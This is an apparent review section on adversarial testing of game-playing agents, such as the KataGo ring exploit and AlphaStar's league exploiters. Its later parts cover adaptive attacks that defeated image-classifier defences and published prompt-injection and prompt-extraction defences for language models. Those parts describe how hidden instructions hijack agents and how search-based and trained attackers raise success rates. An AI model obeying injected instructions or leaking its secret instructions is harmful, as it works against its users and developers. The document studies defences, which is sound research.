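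The ring exploit worked on the original KataGo too, as the table shows. The first column gives the number of positions KataGo examined before each move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The last two rates come from few games and could easily be off by ten percentage points, but they suggest that more search helps KataGo without making it safe. At 10 million positions, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

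An adversary could beat KataGo by being better at Go rather than by exploiting a specific weakness, so Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against other players. It lost to human amateurs, even though KataGo is far stronger than any human. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. A checkpoint that had used 7.6% was already winning 94% of its games against the patched program when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

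More conventional testing had missed the exploit. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. They also tried several hand-written attacks. None worked well against the patched program, though one won almost half its games as White against the original. Scripted adversaries can evidently find some faults in a superhuman program, but nobody had thought to script the strategy behind the ring exploit.

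A changed agent needs a new test because the change can introduce a weakness, as the patch to KataGo did. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary from a different starting point, and it beat the patched program by reaching positions where the correct move was to pass. The patched program could not pass there and had to sacrifice its own stones. The same adversary lost to the original program, which did not have this weakness.

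### Transfer to other programs and to people

The Go results suggest that testers can only partly rely on training an adversary once and reusing it, because it doesn't work equally well against every agent. An adversary trained against the newest KataGo also beat a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it did poorly against a very early one. An adversary trained only against the very early checkpoint did poorly against the later two. Wang and colleagues infer that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses.

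The ring adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. These results are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, especially since its search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponents. Both win rates are still far below its 97% against KataGo.

People transferred the exploit much more successfully. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to build and capture the rings unaided. Playing on a public server, this expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The expert also beat Leela Zero, which was examining 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the exploit against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

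Leela Zero thus shares KataGo's weakness, but the stored adversary had learned to exploit it in a way that suited KataGo. If a fixed suite had contained this adversary, Leela Zero would have won about 94% of its games against it, and its developers might have concluded that rings were not a serious problem. A person who understood the strategy could adjust the moves to the new opponent, and further training might have done the same for the adversary. The result also suggests that library builders should store a description of the strategy along with the network that first found it.

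Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend attacking strong systems in other games. Go also has complete information and a clear winner, which makes the search and the scoring easier than in most settings where agents interact.

### Retraining as part of a benchmark

VGC-Bench, by Angliss and colleagues, makes retraining part of its standard test for Pokémon, a game with hidden information and a good deal of chance. To measure an agent's exploitability, a user freezes the agent, trains an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, and reports the highest win rate the adversary reaches. If the agent can play several teams, the protocol calls for a separate adversary for each team and takes the worst case, much as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner take the best attack for each image.

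The adversary starts from a network that imitates human players, so that it wins often enough to learn. Angliss and colleagues call the result a lower bound and advise running more trials whenever the adversary wins less than 100% of the time.

They applied the test to their four strongest agents, which had trained with 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. After 3 million training steps, the adversaries won about 100% of their games against each agent. The single-team agent had won all five of its matches against an intermediate human player and had beaten an expert who had qualified for the world championships. In the human matches, strong players learned to beat the agent after enough games in a row, which hinted at the problem.

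When every agent scores about 100%, though, the test can't rank them, but ordinary matches could. The single-team agent beat the 30-team agent 92 games to 8 when they played with a team both knew from training. Angliss and colleagues could get more from their test by recording how many steps each adversary needed to reach a given win rate, as Timbers and colleagues suggest. For now, the retrained adversaries show that none of the four agents is safe against a dedicated opponent, and a developer has to look at the ordinary matches to see which agent plays best.

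### The adversary's goal in mixed-motive games

In Go, poker and Pokémon battles, an adversary that tries to win also harms the agent as much as it can. In a mixed-motive game, doing well and harming the agent are separate goals, so the tester has to decide which one to reward.

In a long Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's scores, an adversary trained to maximize its own score against a tit-for-tat agent will learn to cooperate, because steady cooperation earns it 3 points per round and steady defection only about 1. The agent also gets 3, so the test reveals no weakness. An adversary trained to minimize the agent's score will defect throughout, which leaves both players with about 1 point per round. Against an agent that always cooperates, both adversaries will defect, and the agent will get 0.

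The second adversary makes tit for tat look much worse than the first does, but the low score reflects the game more than any fault in the agent, because no agent can average more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. A tester who wants to know whether others can gain by exploiting the agent should reward the adversary for its own payoff, while one who worries about sabotage should reward it for reducing the agent's payoff.

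Neither adversary would reveal a flaw in an agent that always defects, so a tester who retrains adversaries still needs a set of ordinary co-players like those in Melting Pot.

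## The case for a growing library, as in AlphaStar's league

A fixed suite exposes only the weaknesses that its stored adversaries exploit, while a retrained adversary is fitted to one version of one agent. Some developers combine the two approaches by continually training new exploiters against the current agent and storing a frozen copy of each, so every later version faces all the attacks found so far. As the library grows, the lower bound it gives on any one agent's exploitability can only tighten or stay the same.

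The stored copies matter because adversaries can lose effective attacks as they keep training. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained adversaries and wind-farm controllers against each other using several methods. With two of them, the later adversaries did less damage to a standard expert controller than the first ones had, so a tester who kept only the newest adversary would have lost the better attack.

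The best-known growing library is the league that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, put up buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and call for different tactics. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built the league mainly to train a strong player but also used it to look for weaknesses.

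### Twelve learning agents and almost 900 frozen ones

An agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through the same strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all past versions equally, but DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even this did not produce strong StarCraft agents. The post compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's weaknesses, and who doesn't need to beat everybody else.

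Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, four for each race. All started from networks trained to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

| Learning agents | Opponents | When an agent adds a copy | Return to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | Current main agents and all frozen players | Every 2 billion training steps | Never |
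| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, sometimes their older copies | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| 6 league exploiters | All frozen players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Each agent trained at about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took around 11 hours and 4 billion around 22.

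Main agents played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against all the frozen players. They played the other 15% against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, they played these games in self-play too.

A main exploiter is trained to find faults in the current main agents, and a league exploiter is trained to find a strategy that no player in the league can beat. A new main exploiter may lose too often to learn anything, so while it wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it spends half its time playing their older copies. The adversary in the KataGo experiments similarly started against old checkpoints and moved on to later ones.

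The resets make the attacks more varied. An exploiter that has found one weakness could keep refining the same attack, whereas one that restarts from human-like play may find a different weakness. Exploiters can also specialise, because they don't have to withstand attacks themselves. But the resets leave a main exploiter less than a day to catch up with a main agent that may have trained for weeks.

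### Choosing which stored opponent to play

If an agent picked its opponents from 900 players at random, it would spend most of its games beating players it already beats. Vinyals and colleagues choose opponents by how hard they are, which they call prioritised fictitious self-play. If x(B) is the agent's current win rate against frozen player B, then

chance of playing B = (1 − x(B))^p / (sum of (1 − x(C))^p over all frozen players C)

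A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the rule with p = 2 to train pursuing and fleeing drones. The table shows the rule applied to a league of three frozen players. It also shows a second rule, with weight x(1 − x), which the AlphaStar team used for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

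| Agent's win rate x | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Weight x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

The first rule assigns three-quarters of the games to the opponent that usually wins. The second assigns more games to evenly matched opponents, which suits a learner that would otherwise lose nearly every game.

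This rule differs most from random choice in a large league. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against 899 frozen players and only 10% against one exploiter. Random choice would give the exploiter one game in 900. With p = 2, the exploiter gets 0.81 / (899 × 0.01 + 0.81), or about 8% of all games. An agent that trains for its average result can ignore a rare exploit, but under this rule it keeps meeting the exploit until it learns to counter it. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst case.

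An agent that beats the newest players may still lose to older ones. The league's Protoss players formed about 3 million three-way cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games and at least one player was an exploiter. Only about 200 such cycles consisted entirely of main agents.

A smaller experiment compared ways of choosing opponents. An agent trained by self-play alone reached an Elo rating (a measure of strength calculated from game results) of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that mixed self-play with prioritised opponents. But the self-play agent's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent, a difference that the ratings mostly did not show.

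### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the effect of adding exploiters, using one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and shorter training. They began with a league of main agents, then added the two kinds of exploiter one at a time.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
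| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Testers first play every member of league A against every member of league B. They then treat the choice of player as a game in its own right, in which each side picks a mixture of its players that the other side can exploit as little as possible. If p(i) and q(j) are the chances of picking player i from A and player j from B, then

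relative population performance of A = sum over all pairs of p(i) × q(j) × (chance that i beats j)

Suppose that league A has one player for each move in rock-paper-scissors, that league B has no scissors player, and that a tie counts as half a win. A's best mixture is paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, while B's is rock one-third of the time and paper two-thirds. A then scores 67%. If B had a scissors player too, A would score 50%. So a league scores higher on this measure if it has strategies that the other league can't counter, even if some of its players are weak on average.

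Both columns show large gains from adding exploiters. The opponents used for the Elo ratings were not entirely neutral, though, because 40 of them came from early in a full league run. Main agents that had trained with league exploiters had practised against similar players. Relative population performance is limited in a different way, because a strategy missing from both leagues can't affect it.

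### Testing AlphaStar outside its own league

A rising win rate within the league is weak evidence of robustness, because main agents train against every stored player. One of the AlphaStar team's two other checks was the performance of the main exploiters, which repeatedly restarted training from scratch against the current main agents. The exploiters' performance fell as league training went on.

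The other check was a set of held-out adversaries. The team trained validation agents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as early flying units or a "cannon rush", in which a player builds gun turrets next to the enemy base at the start. These agents came from a run without exploiters and took no part in the league. A main agent had to win more than 80 of 160 games to count as having beaten one. The share that the main agents beat rose steadily over the 44 days. (One figure caption describes the result the other way round, but the axis label and the main text agree that the main agents improved.)

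Vinyals and colleagues read both trends as signs of growing robustness. The validation result is easier to interpret because the 17 opponents stayed the same while the main agents changed. As in Liar's Poker, the exploiters may have declined partly because of their own training, which lasted less than a day each time.

AlphaStar then played people on Battle.net, the game's official online service, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players. It used anonymous accounts, and the service chose its opponents. The team stopped an earlier round after 50 games because the anonymity had been compromised. These conditions suited estimating ordinary playing strength, but they gave opponents little chance to study AlphaStar over many games. The team acknowledged that the matches did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. In DeepMind's post, the professional player Grzegorz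 "MaNa" Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites published recordings of games in which top-ranked players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush. The AlphaStar team had listed a cannon rush as an example of a validation strategy. As with the ring exploit in Go, a skilled person may carry out a strategy much better than a stored adversary does.

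### Exploiters that can't keep up

Later work on StarCraft suggests that weak exploiters are a problem. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method for one race and one map, with one main agent and four exploiters. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at about 1/30. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

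Giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per round, so the league would have gained very few players. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that was never reset, and they fell further behind as training went on. The network trained to imitate humans was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each reset set an exploiter back further.

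Han and colleagues therefore changed how exploiters start. They fine-tuned six versions of the human-imitating network, each on games with a particular unit or strategy. They also let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that was still winning 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, because such a predecessor is competitive but can still improve. In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a wider range of units, and the main agents trained against them did better than those from the AlphaStar copy. After 57 days and some further changes, the final agents won 35 of 36 games against expert players. These games are also weak evidence about exploitability, since no opponent played more than 13.

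Huang and colleagues found that the exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar also gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that free exploration had become too slow at finding a strong agent's faults. Their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a specific strategy from a set of 193 extracted from human games. Half of the exploiters' training rounds use strategies that the main agent carries out poorly, and these exploiters start from the network trained to imitate humans. Another 30% use the main agent's most successful strategies and start from a copy of the main agent, so they can focus on small errors in its play. In the remaining 20%, exploiters search freely as before.

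ROA-Star also trains its agents to scout and to predict what the opponent is building. The table compares ROA-Star with the AlphaStar copy after ten days of training on the same hardware. The opponents were all the players from both leagues.

| Measure | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance of the league | 22% | 78% |

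The averages are only 14 percentage points apart, but the AlphaStar copy had at least one opponent that beat it almost every time. The copy trained for far fewer steps than the original, so the 1% figure does not apply to the AlphaStar that played on Battle.net.

A shorter experiment tested the two changes separately and showed that better exploiters and a better view of the opponent each helped. After five days, the main agent's lowest win rate against the other main agents was 6% for the AlphaStar copy, 21% with the new exploiters, 19% with scouting and prediction, and 50% with both.

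Huang and colleagues then ran a test that the Battle.net games could not provide, in which three professional players each played ROA-Star 20 times. The games were split into two sessions a week apart, and the players could watch recordings between games. Two of them chose to be paid more for a win than for a loss. ROA-Star started ahead of all three, but its win rate dropped as they learned how it played. It won 12 of its 20 games against one player and 10 of 20 against each of the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it continually. The results support that conclusion for 20 games, but since ROA-Star's win rate was falling, the players might have found such a strategy in another 20.

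*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits league training with making agents more robust in a fighting game, but people could still beat the agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing their low kicks.

### Growing pools for programs written by language models

The idea also works when a language model writes the agent as an ordinary program. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs for three-a-side capture the flag. The search scores each new program against a pool of opponents and builds on the best programs. Progress tends to stall once the programs have adapted to a fixed pool, so the researchers' system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool.

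FAMOU also doubles the weight of the opponent that is hardest for the champion. If five opponents each count for 20% of the score, the hardest one goes up to 40% and the other four drop to 15% each. This has much the same purpose as AlphaStar's matchmaking rule, but it changes how games are scored instead of which games are played.

The final test used five familiar opponents and five that had played no part in the search. FAMOU's programs won 74% of their games against the familiar opponents and 62% against the new ones. ShinkaEvolve, a rival system with a fixed pool and the same language model, won 78% and 34%, so a test against only the familiar opponents would have ranked it above FAMOU.

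It is less clear how much of this comes from the growing pool. FAMOU used more computing power than its rivals, and Li and colleagues did only one run of each version with a part removed. Without the growing pool, the overall score fell from 0.521 to 0.450, a difference that could be due to chance. The score dropped more, to 0.385, when they relied on three games per opponent instead of confirming promising programs with 20. In their early trials, scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from 20 to 40, so a library that adds champions after only a few games can fill up with lucky programs.

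### What to put in the pool

A growing pool can also become too similar to the agent it trains. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents for a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. The basic pool had 30 fixed opponents, and each agent added a frozen copy of itself every 10,000 games. Over 1.25 million games this comes to about 125 copies, so by the end most of the pool was past versions of the agent.

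In a second version, the agent had to choose a fixed opponent at least 40% of the time. This version did best against all four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But in a playoff among the 20 strongest trained agents, its agents' average rank was 17.7. The random player and the rule-based program had been in the training pool, so the language models are the better test of unfamiliar opponents. Practice against one kind of opponent hurt results against the other here, so a developer has to decide which kind matters more.

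All these games have a winner and a loser, but Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, tried a growing library in a mixed-motive game. Six agents share a resource over 100 steps, and at each step every agent either claims one unit or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit. Two or more claimers split what is left after a fraction c goes to waste, so if c is 0.5, two claimers get a quarter of a unit each. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has least. A free rider does well if the other agents always yield, but agents that always fight back waste resources even when there is no free rider to deter.

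Savcı trained cooperative agents in rounds. Each round added a newly trained free rider to a frozen pool, and the cooperators trained against the whole pool. To test the cooperators, Savcı froze them and trained another free rider against them from scratch. Savcı measured the free rider's share of the resource divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means that it took everything. Cooperators trained against the growing pool held the new free rider to between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on c. Those trained against a single fixed script that always claims allowed 1.9 to 2.2.

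Two further results complicate the case for keeping old copies. At the two lower levels of waste, cooperators did about as well without a frozen pool, whether they trained with one free rider that kept learning or with four. The benefit in this game came from practice against an adversary that learns, and the stored history added little that Savcı could measure.

The always-claiming script was also a harder test than the newly trained free rider. When 90% of a contested unit went to waste, the script took 3.9 times its fair share from cooperators that had trained with the growing pool. The trained free rider had learned to avoid retaliation by waiting until the last quarter of the game, while the script claimed at every step regardless. Part of the gap comes from measuring shares, because a free rider that provokes a wasteful fight can take a larger share of a smaller total without earning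 more. But the gap still matters to a tester worried about stubborn or malicious co-players, and a library of only trained exploiters would have missed it. Savcı therefore tests against both kinds of free rider and reports the worse result.

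## How much do fixed adversaries miss?

A growing library still contains only the attacks that somebody has already found. To measure what a stored set of adversaries misses, a tester has to compare it with a retrained adversary on the same agent. Few researchers have done this. In rock-paper-scissors, the stored set found about three-quarters of the weakness that the retrained adversary found. In one large series of tests on language models, a stored attack found about a seventh of what the retrained attack did.

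### Rock-paper-scissors

Lanctot and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each of their 43 programs, they recorded the most that any other program in the collection won from it over a 1,000-round match. They then trained eight learners against that program over millions of matches and recorded the most that any of them won. Four learners used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each move has done in each situation, and four used IMPALA, a method based on neural networks. In each group, one learner received only the last round as input, and the others received the last three, five and ten rounds.

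The best stored opponent won 316.1 points on average and the best learner won 420.3, so the library found this share of what training found:

316.1 / 420.3 ≈ 75.2%

For most programs, the share was between 50% and 100%. This consistency is a good result for fixed suites, and it is why Lanctot and colleagues kept using the library, which takes less compute. But the range is wide enough to affect rankings. Two programs that each lose 200 points to the library could lose 200 and 400 points to a trained adversary.

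The average also overstates the library's performance because it includes five very simple programs, such as one that always plays rock. Each loses nearly all 1,000 points to some stored opponent, so no adversary could do much better. If the learners also won nearly everything from these five, the library averaged about 226 points against the other 38 programs, or 66% of the learners' 344.

For some programs, we can work out the best response from their rules, without training. The table compares that response with the library's best result.

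| Program | How it plays | Most that a stored program won | Most that any opponent could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKBOT | Always rock | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ROTATEBOT | Rock, paper, scissors in turn | 998 | 1,000 |
| R226BOT | 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors | 400 | 400 |
| TEXTBOT | A fixed sequence based on the text of the contest rules | 185 | 1,000 |
| PIBOT | A fixed sequence based on the digits of pi | 81 | 1,000 |

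PIBOT plays the same 1,000 moves in every match. To an opponent that has never played it, the moves look almost random, so even the best stored program won only 81 points. An adversary that trained on PIBOT over many matches could memorise the sequence and win every round. The stored programs can't do this because they start each match with no memory of earlier ones.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested an agent built on a language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, and it has a similar weakness. The model predicted the opponent's next move, and the agent always played whatever beat the likeliest prediction. Its worst result against the library was a loss of only 45.8 points, and its overall score would have put it fourth among the 43 programs. But the agent always played the same move after the same history, so an opponent with its own copy of the model could compute each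 move in advance and win all 1,000 rounds.

The library did as well as it did partly because it is unusually strong. Of the 43 programs, 25 were contest entries. The organisers had told entrants to expect some weak opponents, so many wrote programs that look for patterns and exploit them, with 1,000 rounds to do so. The game also has only three moves, which makes a good counter fairly easy to find.

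Most entrants had also written their programs independently, so they had little chance to tune them against the rest of the collection. Such tuning can raise scores. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a learner on all 43 programs, it won about 220 points per match against them. Learners trained on 33 programs won only 120 to 130 points per match against the ten left out of their training.

### Other games

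Testing against a single strong opponent can miss many more weaknesses than testing against a varied library. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studies Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI contests. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, picks its moves directly from a neural network. Rubin built an agent that also searches through possible turns, and one version of it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then froze each agent and trained an attacker against it. The attackers eventually won 90.1% of their games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against an agent that used search.

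A developer who had relied on games against ByteRL would have judged the two agents equal. But part of the 28-point difference could come from Rubin's agent knowing which cards were in its opponent's deck during the attacks. It did not know this in the games it split evenly with ByteRL, and knowing the deck raised its ordinary win rate to about 60%. The agent also ran a smaller search during the attacks, which probably hurt its results.

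Ratings from ordinary matches can hide weaknesses too. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games, trained a separate exploiter against the highest-rated agent from each of several training methods. Every exploiter eventually won more than half of its games.

There is less evidence from mixed-motive games. Piche and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cooperated so readily when set to think only briefly that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could exploit it. A learner trained against their own agent, which punishes greed and rewards cooperation, learned to cooperate. Training can therefore find exploits in these games too, but the experiment does not measure how many exploits a fixed set of co-players would have found.

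### Image classifiers

Research on attacking image classifiers has a longer record, but the comparison is slightly different. The developers of a defence test it first, and outsiders later attack it with a method designed for that defence. The gap between the two results reflects both how much the outsiders adapted their attack and how hard each side tried.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except for two with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine hid or distorted the gradient that most attacks follow. They count six of these as completely broken and one as partly broken, since their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The other two, which train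 the classifier on adversarial examples, were as robust as their developers claimed. Their developers had tested them with strong attacks and made more modest claims.

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, shows how a test can go wrong. It replaces each brightness value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, for example, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attack has no gradient to follow. The developers designed an attack for this format, and the classifier still labelled 50% of images correctly under it. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, raised this to 80%.

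In the developers' own tests, accuracy was 80% under the attack designed for this defence, but only 67% on images they had altered to fool a different network. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen it, so the special attack must have been too weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept the encoding but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%, so the encoding had made the defence worse, although the developers' test had shown an improvement.

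Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences in 2020. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and did not drop any because of the results. Nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. For example, k-Winners Take All makes the network's output jump erratically, and its developers reported 50.0% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

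Another of the thirteen, "The Odds are Odd", tries to detect adversarial images by adding random noise to them. It measures the network's preference for its chosen label over another label, which we can call the lead, and calculates

shift = (lead in the image as submitted) − (average lead in noisy copies)

Suppose noise reduces an ordinary image's lead from 6 to 5. The shift is 1, so the detector accepts the image. Some attacks make the network as confident as possible in the wrong label, so the lead might fall from 20 to 8, a shift of 12. Others make the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so the lead might fall from 1 to −9, a shift of 10, when noise restores the correct label. The detector rejects both attacked images.

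The developers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial images. They had also tried an attack that accounted for the noise, but it still aimed for the highest possible confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until the network gave it nearly the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. The detector then caught at most 17% of the attacks, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise.

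Not all of this carries over to co-players. An adversary that learns by trial and error doesn't need the evaluated agent's gradient, so hiding the gradient would offer little protection in a game. Detecting adversaries by their familiar habits is more relevant, because an agent could learn to recognise how stored adversaries behave and still be helpless against one that behaves like an ordinary partner until late in the game, as Savcı's trained free rider did.

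### Twelve defences for language models

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a language model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model works for the outsider instead of the user. Prompt injection is more like facing a hostile co-player, because the attacker benefits by harming the user.

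*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against these attacks. The defences included instructions added to the model's prompt, retraining, filters placed in front of the model, and secrets that the attacker was not supposed to know. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences using reinforcement learning, gradient methods, an automated search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a contest for human attackers. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark with stored attacks, and the automated search raised it to 96%.

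That benchmark, AgentDojo, gives an agent everyday office tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data it reads. Nasr and colleagues combined four models with seven defences and with no defence, and reported results for both a stored attack template and the search. The table shows the success rates for some of these combinations.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, search |
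|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters incoming text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini looks perfectly safe when tested against the stored template, even without a defence. Averaged over all 32 combinations, the template succeeded 12% of the time and the search 84%, so the template's success rate was about 14% of the search's. The equivalent figure for the rock-paper-scissors library was 75%.

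Two features of the test widen this gap. The suite here is a single template, and a larger collection would surely have succeeded more often. The search could also make up to 800 attempts at each task and needed only one success. When it succeeded, the median number of attempts was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, so a stored library of a hundred varied attacks might have closed part of the gap just by having more tries.

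The search also missed attacks that people found. On 29 scenarios that the search and the human contestants both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favored the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, a tester who relied on the search alone would have missed a vulnerability in nearly a third of the scenarios.

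Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers don't show which defence is better, because the benchmarks differed and they chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. On AgentDojo, they also left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them are bound to fail in most of the scenarios used. Their twelve successes show that the reassuring results for the defences they attacked were wrong, but not that every kind of defence fails. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar result by Zhan and colleagues, who got past each of eight prompt-injection defences more than half of the time.

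A filter can lower the attack success rate by blocking legitimate work along with attacks, much as an agent that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma avoids exploitation by giving up cooperation. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

### Measurements from 2026

Later tests have mostly found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences and an undefended model on AgentDojo, comparing the most successful of several stored attacks on each with the most successful of six adaptive ones. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the stored attacks had an average success rate of 21.7%, about half the adaptive attacks' 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

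Using several stored attacks instead of one may partly explain why this gap is smaller. But He and colleagues ran the stored attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they selected as vulnerable, to save computing. That choice probably exaggerates the gap. Their own defence, which trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's request, kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%.

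Testing with stored attacks can also rank defences wrongly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, and uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against stored attacks, but it let through 57.4% of attacks from the trained attackers, compared with 37.0% for ACT. On a small Gemma model, both methods stopped nearly all stored attacks, but neither withstood a trained attacker.

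How long an adaptive attacker keeps trying matters as much as whether it adapts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them with ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, the attacker had some fragments but had not fully broken any defence. When the test continued, it extracted all three secrets from five defences that relied on the model to protect itself, after 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277 rounds. Progress was sudden each time, so the early rounds gave little indication of how long a defence would last.

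Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, report that one defence, a filter that blocks any answer containing text from the secret instructions, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But their scoring program also detected leaks by looking for the exact text of the secrets and instructions. A password given backwards could have passed the filter and counted as no leak, so the perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. All the other defences combined leaked minor fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks.

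Other defences have held at least partly. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for agents that install add-on skills, which can contain hostile instructions. The attacker adapted to the finished guard, using the same budget as against unguarded agents. Attacks on privacy succeeded 8.3% of the time, down from 43.3% without the guard. The success rate of attacks that interfered with a skill's intended function fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An average across all attack types would hide how little the guard helped against the second type.

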